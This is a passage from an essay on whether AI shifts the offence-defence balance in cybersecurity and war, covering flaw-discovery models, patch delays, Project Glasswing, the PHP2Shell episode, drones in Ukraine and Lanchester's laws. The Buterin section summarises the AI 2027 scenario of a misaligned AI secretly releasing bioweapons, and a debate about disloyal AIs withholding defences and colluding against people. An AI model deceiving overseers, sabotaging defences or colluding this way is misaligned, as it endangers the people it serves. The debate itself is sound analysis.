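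Software flaws follow the same pattern. Suppose a system has n flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have a probability q of finding any one of them, independently of each other. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. For each flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender does not is q(1 − q), so on average the attacker has nq(1 − q) usable flaws. For a system with 20 flaws, this gives:

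| Probability that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws each side finds, on average | Flaws only the attacker finds, on average | Chance that the attacker has at least one to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 99.7% |
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.8 | 85% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 18% |

The calculation assumes that the defender repairs each flaw the moment it finds it, whereas real repairs take time.

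Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool as equivalent to more effort. If an AI model raised q from 0.1 to 0.5 for both sides, they would gain the same ability, but the attacker would have almost three times as many usable flaws. If a later model raised q to 0.99, the attacker would have almost none. The usefulness premise would be false for the first model, while the second would help the defender more than the attacker. However, as the last column shows, where a single flaw is enough to do serious damage, a defender that finds 90% of its flaws is hardly safer than one that finds 10% if the attacker has improved equally.

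This pattern arises whenever four conditions hold. First, the attacker makes almost no progress at any point the defender has fully covered. Second, the defender can cover every point if it spends enough. Third, if it spends less, it leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit. Fourth, the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any one point, and almost nothing if it fails at all of them.

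Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship. On average, one missile gets through if both sides fire 10, and ten get through if both fire 100. The ship can't pack interceptors closely enough to block every missile, because they would get in one another's way. Drones might do better, since they can hover and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain that defensive swarms would ever fill the air around a target.

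### How far the software result can be trusted

The result for software depends on three further assumptions. One is Garfinkel and Dafoe's assumption that each side finds flaws independently of the other. They note that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. In the extreme case, where both sides ran the same model in the same way and it always found the same flaws, the attacker would find none that the defender had not also found. A defender may therefore gain more from having the attacker's own model than from a different but equally good one.

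They also assume that no new flaws appear. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) shows how much this matters for attacks on AI systems, such as prompts that trick a chatbot into misusing its tools. The defender will eventually stop every attack if the number of possible attacks is fixed, each has at least some minimum chance of being discovered in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. With 20 attacks and a 10% chance of discovery per round, 60 rounds are enough for a 95% probability of stopping them all.

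If developers keep extending the system, for instance by letting it handle longer conversations, new attacks keep becoming possible. The defender will still eventually stop any particular attack, but at any given time another may work. Real software also keeps changing, so defenders reach the favourable end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) suggests that the common pattern, in which the attacker has the advantage first and the defender later, can be reversed. In its model, a defender can start with the advantage and lose it as it invests more in AI. The attacker's AI works partly by eroding the protection that the defender's AI provides, and this effect gets stronger as the defender invests more.

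The third assumption is that both sides make the effort. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many organisations don't. They cite a British government survey in which only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, and only 19% had given staff cybersecurity training in the past year. If an attacker finds 90% of a company's 20 flaws and the company finds 10%, the attacker knows of about 16 flaws that the company has missed, compared with 1.8 if both find 90%.

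Until recently, neglect of this kind was often a reasonable gamble, because skilled hackers were scarce and had more profitable targets. AI makes each extra attack much cheaper, so criminals can profit from attacking companies that were not worth their time before. Large technology firms may use the same AI to remove flaws from their software before release, but a country's exposure to cyberattack still depends partly on companies that may never use the defensive tools available to them.

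### Whether the balance has ever changed much

In these models, the offence-defence balance can shift a long way. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that in practice it hardly ever does. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head from 1400 to 2013, which has large swings but almost no long-run trend. He challenged those who believe that technology shifts the balance to explain why the death rate was about the same in 1640, when armies fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft.

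Tabarrok found the same stability in cyberspace and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace, and viruses have not overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable effect on biological attacks. He suggested this is because every attacker also has to defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs good security too, so a technology that helps only with attacking changes less than it seems to. He thought anyone who expects AI to be different needs a lot of evidence.

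His figures for war show less than he supposed, because deaths do not measure the balance between attack and defence. Critics pointed out that the number of deaths depends heavily on how many people a state will sacrifice before it gives up. In the First World War, defenders in trenches had a great advantage, yet the death rate was among the highest on the graph. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe) gives a theoretical reason why deaths do not track the balance. In its model, two states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They stay at peace when defence is very strong, while war is likely but tends to be short when attack is very strong. The longest and most destructive wars happen in between, where neither side can win quickly and extra weapons make the most difference. A large shift towards attack could therefore raise the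 number of deaths, lower it or leave it unchanged.

One of their examples falls within Tabarrok's period. For more than a century, Japan's warlords found it hard to conquer and hold large territories. In the late sixteenth century, three successive leaders reorganised their armies, adopted new technology and united the country. Attack had become easier, and more than 250 years of relative peace followed. Someone who looked only at the death rate would probably conclude that defence had become stronger.

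The evidence from cybersecurity has a different problem, because people adapt to the risk by putting valuable things online only when they expect to be able to protect them. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams of brilliant people to break one another's codes and often succeeded. Today anyone can download encryption that, as far as is publicly known, no government can break directly. This enormous shift towards defence made online commerce possible, but it doesn't show up in the share of the internet lost to hackers, because people put more online as it became safer to do so.

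Spending is no better as a measure, because people interpret its growth differently. Tabarrok noted that the American military's cybersecurity budget grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy, and attributed this to more of the economy being online. Others treat rapid growth in defensive spending as a sign that attackers have the advantage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several competing measures, including spending, damage and difficulty, and expresses doubt that asking which side the balance favours is very useful.

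Tabarrok's explanation also has a gap, because a state that must both attack and defend may still find attacking cheaper. The Course Correct, a blog about catastrophic risk, illustrates this with two invented countries. For every dollar Nationplace spends, Countryland would need three dollars to attack it successfully or six to defend against it. For every dollar Countryland spends, Nationplace would need about 17 cents to attack or about 33 cents to defend itself. Nationplace is much stronger, but attacking is cheaper than defending for both countries. If both acquired a technology that made attacking cheaper still, each would have more reason to strike first, even if their relative strength stayed the same.

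The most serious objection is that large swings can be disastrous even if there is no long-run trend. Tabarrok's graph has a logarithmic vertical axis, and the death rate moves between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people a year. One critic asked readers to imagine deaths from pandemics rising ten-thousandfold before returning to normal. The record also has survivorship bias, because nobody would be drawing the graph if one of the swings had destroyed civilisation. Like Luttwak's paradoxical logic, Tabarrok's evidence counts more against lasting dominance than against sudden shifts.

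### Buterin's case for defence with superhuman AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., April 2025) is a scenario about superhuman AI. In one of its two endings, an AI that people have failed to align with human values secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons in 2030, then activates them all at once and kills almost everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025) that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay about where they are now. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argued that if the best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

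Buterin estimated that better air might cut transmission of an airborne disease 4-fold, telling people quickly that they are infected 3-fold, and strengthening the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thought enough to stop even measles from spreading. This partly answers the worry that curing a disease is harder than designing one, because air filters can remove a germ that nobody has identified. Such measures help less against a poison in food or water. Buterin conceded that his biological defences would not stop mosquito-sized killer drones, and that a war fought with AI-designed germs would be extremely dangerous even with them. But a good chance that an attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already had a great deal to lose.

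He expected software defenders to win in the long run, for reasons close to Garfinkel and Dafoe's. If only an attacker had a superhuman tool for finding software flaws, the attacker would find many, but if everyone had one, developers would use it to check their programs before release. To protect people against manipulation, he proposed that they have their own loyal AI, only slightly less capable than the one trying to persuade them.

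Buterin said this depends on three preconditions. The leading AI must not control every local authority responsible for physical security, must not be able to hack all their defences at once, and must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He also accepted that defence becomes unrealistic if one party gets very far ahead of everyone else. He concluded that spreading the technology is important for keeping a balance of power, and that racing to create a single dominant AI is dangerous even for the side that wins.

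Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival AI loyal to people could defeat any particular plan of attack. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because the leading companies might already have merged or driven the others out of business, and the AIs they built might all be disloyal. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that people in the AI 2027 scenario would get their defensive technology from the very AIs they needed protection against, and those AIs could produce poor versions or none at all. Lukas Finnveden added that several disloyal AIs would have reason to join forces against people and divide the gains.

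Tom Davidson, who also took part, was more hopeful because he thought an AI that held back useful defences would risk exposure. A company could ask human experts for their best ideas and check whether the AI had left any out. Kokotajlo answered that a few employees might become suspicious but would struggle to convince everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked why nobody had already made an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged.

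These replies mostly don't dispute the usefulness premise. Kokotajlo, Demski and Finnveden deny that people would have a capable AI on their side, which is a problem of access, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would act soon enough. Kokotajlo also said that the real outcome would probably be messier than the quick defeat in his scenario. His remaining dispute with Davidson was about timing. Kokotajlo feared that a loyal AI six months behind a disloyal one would lose, while Davidson thought that six months would matter little because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

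## Whether the defender can act before the lead is used

A six-month lead, the gap Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about, helps an attacker a great deal if it can strike next week, but little if it needs four years to build an army. The time premise therefore depends on how long each side takes to act.

### The defender's four delays

A defender has to notice the rival's gain, obtain the same capability or devise a counter, produce enough of it, and put it in place everywhere the attacker might strike. How long each step takes depends on the technology. Producing enough of a new missile may take years. Once a developer has written a fix for a software flaw, copying it takes almost no time, but millions of people may then have to install it.

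A defender can save time by overlapping steps, such as by expanding its factories before its spies have the final design. It may also have a stopgap, such as disconnecting a computer until a fix arrives.

Even if AI speeds up both sides equally, the defender can fall behind if it has a step that AI can't shorten. Suppose the defender needs 210 days and the attacker needs 240. AI then makes both sides ten times faster at everything except the defender's last step, which depends on people testing and installing equipment. The attacker now needs 24 days, and it finishes first if the defender's last step takes four days or more.

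| | Days before AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the gain | 30 | 3 |
| Devising a counter | 60 | 6 |
| Producing it | 30 | 3 |
| Putting it in place everywhere | 90 | 90 |
| Defender's total | 210 | 102 |
| Attacker's total | 240 | 24 |

The defender used to finish 30 days early and now finishes 78 days late. More generally, suppose that before the speedup the attacker needs a days, and the defender needs v days for work that AI can shorten and f days for work that it can't. If AI makes everything except those f days of work k times faster, the defender finishes f − (a − v)/k days late. Here that is 90 − 120/k, so the defender finishes in time only if k is no more than about 1.33. As k grows, the delay approaches 90 days, the length of the step that AI can't shorten.

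The same arithmetic can favour the defender, because the outcome depends on which side has more work that AI can't speed up. If the attacker needed 200 days to build landing craft, and AI could not shorten that either, the defender would have at least 200 days to act, however fast the attacker designed them.

In computer security, the defender is often slower to act. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* argues that rapid change generally favours attackers until things settle down, if they ever do. A company has to test a new version of its software before installing it everywhere, because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. An attacker can try an unreliable tool, discard it if it fails, and try another. The fastest attackers can also target the slowest defenders,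 so a country's average response time may matter less than the response time of its slowest important organisation.

Attacks also involve slow steps. A criminal who can write a thousand convincing emails a minute still has to find worthwhile victims, exploit the passwords they give away and launder the money. One expert on the institute's panel said that government hackers are generally limited by intelligence about their targets, not by technical ability. If so, finding flaws faster would help them less than it seems.

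### More software flaws, and a steady share exploited

In 2026, AI sped up the search for software flaws so much that the steps after discovery became easy to see. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 new flaws entered the public records between January and mid-November, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which supplied the count, says researchers found most of them with AI's help. The share that attackers are known to have exploited stayed near 1.4%.

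That share offers limited reassurance, because if the number of flaws doubles, so does the number exploited. Google counts far fewer cases than VulnCheck, presumably by a stricter standard, but it has also seen an increase. It found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about two-thirds more per month (Greig, 2026, *Google*). If many of the flaws that AI finds are trivial, a steady 1.4% would also mean that attackers are exploiting a growing fraction of the serious ones.

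The share for 2026 may still rise, because attackers often exploit old flaws. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 entries in the US government's catalogue of flaws used in real attacks. The median gap between publication and confirmed exploitation was 272 days, and the gap was more than a year for 47% of the flaws. The true gaps are probably shorter, because the catalogue only opened in November 2021 and began with many older flaws.

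Other evidence suggests that attackers can be very quick. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). The figure in Heaton's catalogue is only about 23%. The difference may come from Rapid7's focus on recent attacks, or from the delay before the government confirms a case.

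Defenders are much slower than the attackers Rapid7 describes. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws. An organisation that took 87 days to patch a flaw that attackers began using in the first week would be exposed for at least 80 days. Most organisations would not be attacked through that flaw in that time, but one with a determined enemy could not count on being spared. The data date from February 2026, so they do not show whether the flood of new flaws has since made organisations patch faster or slower.

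Releasing a fix can help attackers, because the fix and its announcement reveal where the flaw is. Attackers can then try to exploit the flaw before everyone has installed the fix. Google's researchers think hackers may be using AI mainly to study fixes and announcements, and less to discover new flaws.

### Glasswing, an attempt to give defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and software maintainers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything as good. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress was now limited by how fast flaws could be verified, disclosed and patched, rather than how fast they could be found. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch. Some open-source maintainers,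 many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed by 2 November and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). On the same date, Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws out of 5,087 reported. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic's report. Only 217 of them are marked as fixed in the ledger.

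Even on Anthropic's count, the backlog grew quickly. By 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Over the next 164 days, it reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day, so the number of reported flaws with no known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Part of the increase may be due to the later count covering more of Anthropic's models.

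Some of this backlog is recent. Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries in the eight weeks after 8 September, and the software industry's usual deadline for publishing a flaw is 90 days after its discovery. But over the same period, the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026), while more than 2,000 older entries remained open. The ledger's "fixed" label lags behind the actual patches, which may partly explain these figures.

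The ledger also contains items that don't need fixing. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. This supports the view that people are the bottleneck, because someone has to read a false report before rejecting it. It also means that not all of the 4,866 are dangerous vulnerabilities.

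The ledger also covers only part of Glasswing, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without listing them there. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) puts the project's total at 129,000 or more verified flaws. Companies that own their code can fix it quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes this largely to their fixing their own code without going through volunteers. The human step is therefore slow for open-source software in particular, and more money or staff could shorten it. In *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, Caswell (2026) makes that case as head of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the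 internet uses.

None of these counts shows how many of the flaws attackers also know about. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. Defenders may have fixed the rest in time, or the rest may not have been worth exploiting. More than 1,600 entries in the ledger were duplicates, often because someone else had reported the flaw first. If other defenders are finding the same flaws, attackers with similar tools probably can too, so keeping a flaw secret while its maintainer works through a queue offers less protection than it used to.

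The head start was also short. On 4 November, seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had done about as well as a later Mythos model on AISI's simulated networks. K3.1 Pro may not match Mythos Preview at finding new flaws, which was Glasswing's purpose, since breaking into a simulated network is a different task. But by then anyone with enough chips could run a strong hacking model, while more than 4,000 of the flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched, as far as the company knew.

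### The PHP emergency

Roughly 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. In 2024, security researchers found several bugs in it that looked worrying but that nobody knew how to exploit, so its developers left them alone. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the research team Calif, with some help from AI, showed in 2026 that attackers could use these bugs to take over servers. Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October.

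The defenders had the lead but lost part of it. Irei (2026) recounts in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that word of the flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Some banks in Japan went offline. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, the first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and mass attempts began shortly after the release. Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

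The attempts mostly failed. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that by 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of them, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. (The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.) SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the first confirmed successes, by 26 October, against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable.

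The fixes and the limits on access came before any reported mass exploitation, probably more because the flaws were hard to exploit than because the defenders were fast. Dozens of experts told Greig that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions (*Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, 2026). If the flaws had been easy to exploit, attackers might have done a great deal of damage in the four days before the fixes and the much longer time before everyone installed them.

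Taking a site offline is a useful stopgap because it protects the site from this kind of attack even if nobody has written a fix, so the owner can put off most of the four steps for a while. But users lose access to the site, which in a war might be what the attacker wanted. The stopgap is therefore more practical for a bank, which can close for a day or two, than for an air-defence network, which can't shut down during an air raid.

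### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Hacking has had less effect on the war in Ukraine than many people expected, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* calls its role "somewhat limited". The most prominent attack came on the morning of the invasion in February 2022, when Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Although the attack was a surprise and the method worked, Ukraine could buy a replacement that already existed, and the first terminals for Starlink, a rival satellite network, arrived four days later.

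Counters to weapons have sometimes come almost as quickly. Excalibur, an American artillery shell, finds its target by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did after six weeks of Russian jamming. Ukrainian assessments obtained by the *Washington Post* describe a slower fall, over several months, to under 10%. Either way, Russia could respond quickly because it already had many jammers. It had to adjust them and move them into place, but production took little time.

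Jamming then did the same to small radio-controlled drones. In a February 2025 study for RUSI, a British defence research institute, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. Drones of this general class still accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A counter that stops most attacks may not be enough if the weapon is cheap and the attacker can keep sending more.

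Drones also show that a defender can find a partial counter to a weapon within months but take years to field one it can afford at scale. Russia began firing Shaheds at Ukraine in September 2022, and within months Ukrainian crews were shooting at them with machine guns mounted on trucks. Interceptor drones costing a few thousand dollars each came into wide use only in 2025, nearly three years after the first attacks. By then Russia was launching thousands of Shaheds a month.

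Some leads did help to win ground. In June 2022 Ukraine began using HIMARS, an American rocket launcher accurate enough to hit ammunition depots and bridges far behind the front. Russia moved its depots back and later learned to jam the rockets, but its troops west of the Dnipro still depended on a few river crossings that Ukraine kept hitting. In November Russia withdrew those troops and gave up the city of Kherson. Ukraine's ground attacks contributed too, but a lead of a few months had helped to produce a lasting gain because the river kept Russia from protecting its supplies as it had elsewhere.

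Russia had a similar success in its own Kursk region, part of which Ukraine had seized in August 2024. Russian units used drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which jamming doesn't affect, to attack the road that supplied the Ukrainian force. Ukraine was also developing such drones but did not field them widely until 2025. In March of that year it lost Sudzha, the main town it held in the region. Russia also had far more troops there, including North Koreans, so it might have retaken the town without the new drones, though probably more slowly.

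Both successes were local, and across the whole front neither side used a new drone or jammer to make a breakthrough that the other could not stop. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, estimated that Russia gained about 4,200 square kilometres in 2024, which is less than 1% of Ukraine. In June 2025, after 18 months of preparation, Ukraine carried out a surprise attack it called Spider's Web, launching more than 100 drones from trucks hidden inside Russia and hitting bombers at several air bases in one day. Russia could not get those aircraft back by learning how the attack had worked, but losing them didn't change who was winning on the ground.

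The time premise therefore held for most gains in this war, but conditions were unusually favourable to it. Both sides had industries, foreign suppliers and plenty of territory to give up while they adapted, and each new weapon was usually a modest improvement on the last. They also had years to adapt because Russia's attempt to seize Kyiv in the first days failed. If it had succeeded, Ukraine could not have used the counters it later developed.

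## How a small lead can decide a war

In Ukraine, most new weapons were slightly better than the old ones and moved the front slightly, much as the proportion premise predicts. Two simple models help show when a slight advantage could win a war. One calculates each side's losses as a battle goes on, and the other calculates each side's chance of winning.

### Lanchester's square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the English engineer Frederick Lanchester explained mathematically why commanders gain so much by concentrating their forces. Many men with guns can shoot at the same opponent, whereas men with swords usually fight one against one, however many others stand behind them.

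Suppose Red has R units left and Blue has B, where a unit might be a soldier, a tank or a ship. Each Red unit destroys r Blue units a day, and each Blue unit destroys b Red units a day. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting at it:

dR/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −rR

Here dR/dt is the rate at which Red's numbers change, and the minus sign means they are falling. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, divides the second equation by the first, which removes time and leaves rR dR = bB dB. Adding up these small losses over the whole battle (integrating both sides) gives

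rR² − bB² = constant

R and B both fall during the battle, but this difference stays the same. If it is positive at the start, Red can't run out of units first, because the difference would then be negative. A side's fighting strength is therefore its units' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number.

Suppose each side has 100 units and Red's are 20% more effective, so that r is 1.2 and b is 1. The constant is 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000. When Blue has no units left, 1.2R² = 2,000, so Red has about 41 units. Without the 20% edge, the two sides would have worn each other down to nothing. The edge has such a large effect because each Blue unit that Red destroys stops shooting, so Red keeps more of its own units, and these destroy Blue faster.

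The effect is weaker if neither side can see its targets and both fire into an area where they know the enemy is. Each side's fire then hits more often when the area holds more enemies, so each side's losses depend on the sizes of both forces: dR/dt = −bRB and dB/dt = −rRB. The same steps show that rR − bB stays constant, which is Lanchester's linear law. Red now ends with about 17 units instead of 41.

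Under either law, a 20% edge lets Red destroy Blue completely, so the proportion premise fails. But that happens only if Blue fights to the end:

| Blue's units left | Red's units left, square law | Red's units left, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 80 | 79 |
| 50 | 61 | 58 |
| 25 | 47 | 38 |
| 0 | 41 | 17 |

*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) reports that many military experts believe a force usually can't keep fighting once it has lost more than half its strength. If Blue withdraws at that point, it has lost 50 units and Red about 40, roughly what one would expect from a 20% edge. An enemy's small lead is much more dangerous to an army that can't withdraw, for instance because it is surrounded.

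Under the square law, a defender can also cancel a 20% edge in weapon effectiveness by fielding about 10% more units. If Blue started with 110 units instead of 100, it would win with 10 left. With 109, it would lose, and Red would have 10 left. Under the linear law, Blue would need 20% more units to match Red.

Lanchester's own example was a machine gun with the firepower of 16 riflemen. He calculated that it would take 250 machine-gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, rather than the 63 needed to match their firepower. With a quarter as many targets, the enemy could aim four times as much fire at each gunner, who would last a quarter as long.

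He also showed why allies need to fight together. An army of 50,000 is evenly matched against armies of 40,000 and 30,000 if it fights them one after the other, because 50² = 40² + 30². If the two smaller armies fought together, they would have nearly twice the larger army's strength. People who expect coalitions to restrain the leader in AI are therefore relying on its rivals to act at the same time.

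### Adding chance

In Lanchester's equations, the stronger side always wins. Economists who study conflict allow for luck with a formula called the contest success function:

chance that the first side wins = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

Here x and y are the two sides' military strengths, and m, the decisiveness of the contest, is how much a difference in strength affects the result. If m is 0, each side has a 50% chance of winning, whatever its strength. If m is 1, a side with twice its opponent's strength has twice its opponent's chance of winning. If m is large enough, even a slight lead makes victory nearly certain. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats Lanchester's equations as the limit in which m is infinite.

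| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 5% lead | With a 20% lead | With twice the strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 67% |
| 3 | 54% | 63% | 89% |
| 10 | 62% | 86% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 73% | 97% | almost 100% |

The proportion premise is a reasonable approximation in the top row and badly wrong in the bottom row. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses decisiveness in a similar way for races to develop a technology.

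A large number of separate engagements makes a war more decisive, because luck tends to average out. Suppose a side with a 20% lead has a 55% chance of winning each engagement, as in the top row, and that whoever wins most of them wins the war. Its chance of winning the war is about 82% with 101 engagements and 97% with 401. This assumes that the loser keeps fighting in the same way. In Ukraine both sides changed their methods every few months, so neither could count on repeating an early success hundreds of times.

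Stalemates make a lead less decisive. Jia and Skaperdas describe a version of the formula in which a side wins only if it does better than its opponent by a large enough margin. The first side's chance of winning becomes x^m / (x^m + cy^m), where c is greater than 1 and a larger c makes draws more common. If m is 10 and c is 5, a side with a 20% lead wins 55% of the time, loses 3% of the time and otherwise draws. A weaker defender that only has to avoid defeat would succeed 45% of the time, compared with 14% if there were no draws.

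### Capabilities that are useless until they work

A small lead matters most when it puts one side past a threshold that the other hasn't reached. Suppose two hostile states each have a port 1,000 kilometres from the other's launch sites. One state's missiles have a range of 1,050 kilometres and the other's have a range of 950. The ranges differ by about 10%, but only the first state can hit the other's port.

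Even with a very high m, the contest success function depends on how the rivals compare with each other, whereas a threshold is a fixed requirement that each rival either meets or doesn't. If the missiles' ranges were 850 and 950 kilometres, the second state would be well ahead in missile design but still unable to reach the port.

Steady improvement can produce a change close to a threshold effect when many things have to go right. Suppose a cyberattack has 50 steps, all of which must succeed. If an AI completes each step with 98% reliability, the whole attack works 36% of the time. At 99.5%, it works 78% of the time. An AI that could notice and repeat a failed step would do better at either reliability, so the difference would be smaller.

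When one state crosses a threshold first, its advantage lasts only until the follower crosses it too. If the state with the 950-kilometre missile adds 1% to its range every month, it can reach the port in a little over five months. Until then, the proportion premise is false, and the leader's advantage depends on what it can do in that time. Thresholds can also favour defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe's border wall, for example, is of little use until it is finished, and a nuclear force can deter an attack if a few warheads would survive it.

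### How well the models fit real wars

Lanchester's square law fits the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945 very well, but the battle is weak evidence for it over other versions of the law. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites an analysis in which the square law had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.90 for the linear law and 0.94 for a third version. Analysts also chose the effectiveness figures after the battle to match the losses, which makes a good fit easier.

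J. H. Engel's 1954 analysis of the same battle implies that each Japanese soldier inflicted casualties about five times as fast as each American. But the Americans had around 3.4 times as many troops, and the square law correctly predicts that they would win, since 3.4² is about 11.5, which is more than five. The battle fit Lanchester's assumptions unusually well because the Japanese garrison could not retreat or get reinforcements.

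At Kursk in 1943, where German and Soviet armies fought over a much larger area, neither law described the daily losses well, because each side's effectiveness changed during the battle. MacKay expects poor fits because Lanchester's equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and few people keep accurate daily records in such conditions. Good records more often describe a series of small engagements.

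MacKay also discusses a more general law in which strength is effectiveness multiplied by the number of units raised to some power. The power is 2 in the square law, 1 in the linear law, and about 0.7 in one analysis of a range of battles. With a power of 0.7, Red would finish the earlier example with only about 8 of its 100 units, but Blue would need 30% more units to cancel Red's edge. If the 0.7 estimate is right, building more of an old weapon does less to offset a better one than Lanchester supposed. But the best-fitting power varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular battle.

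*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) compared military spending with the outcomes of whole conflicts since 1948. A 12% increase in a country's spending was associated with a rise of only 0.52% in its chance of winning. If the sides were otherwise equal, this implies an m below 0.2, far lower than in any row of the table.

This probably understates how much strength matters. Most of the conflicts were civil wars, in which governments often have far more money than the rebels and still struggle to find them. Governments may also spend more when they expect a hard fight. Only about 30% of the conflicts had a clear victor on record, which suggests that draws and unresolved wars are too common to leave out of the formula.

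### Skill against equipment

An army's effectiveness depends partly on what its commanders do, though both models treat it as fixed. In one of MacKay's examples, Red has twice as many units as Green, but Green's are three times as effective. Red wins a single battle, because 2² is more than 3. But if Green can fight half of Red's army first and the other half afterwards, Green wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

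The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the main case for judging armies by how they fight. In his book *Military Power* (2004), he argued that firepower was already so lethal by 1914 that moving large numbers of troops in the open was suicidal, and that later weapons mainly increased the distance at which this was true.

Armies learned to survive by using what Biddle calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire at the enemy to keep it from shooting back. Defenders hold positions in depth, with reserves behind them. Each improvement in an enemy's weapons makes an army that stays exposed more vulnerable, but does relatively little harm to one that uses this system well.

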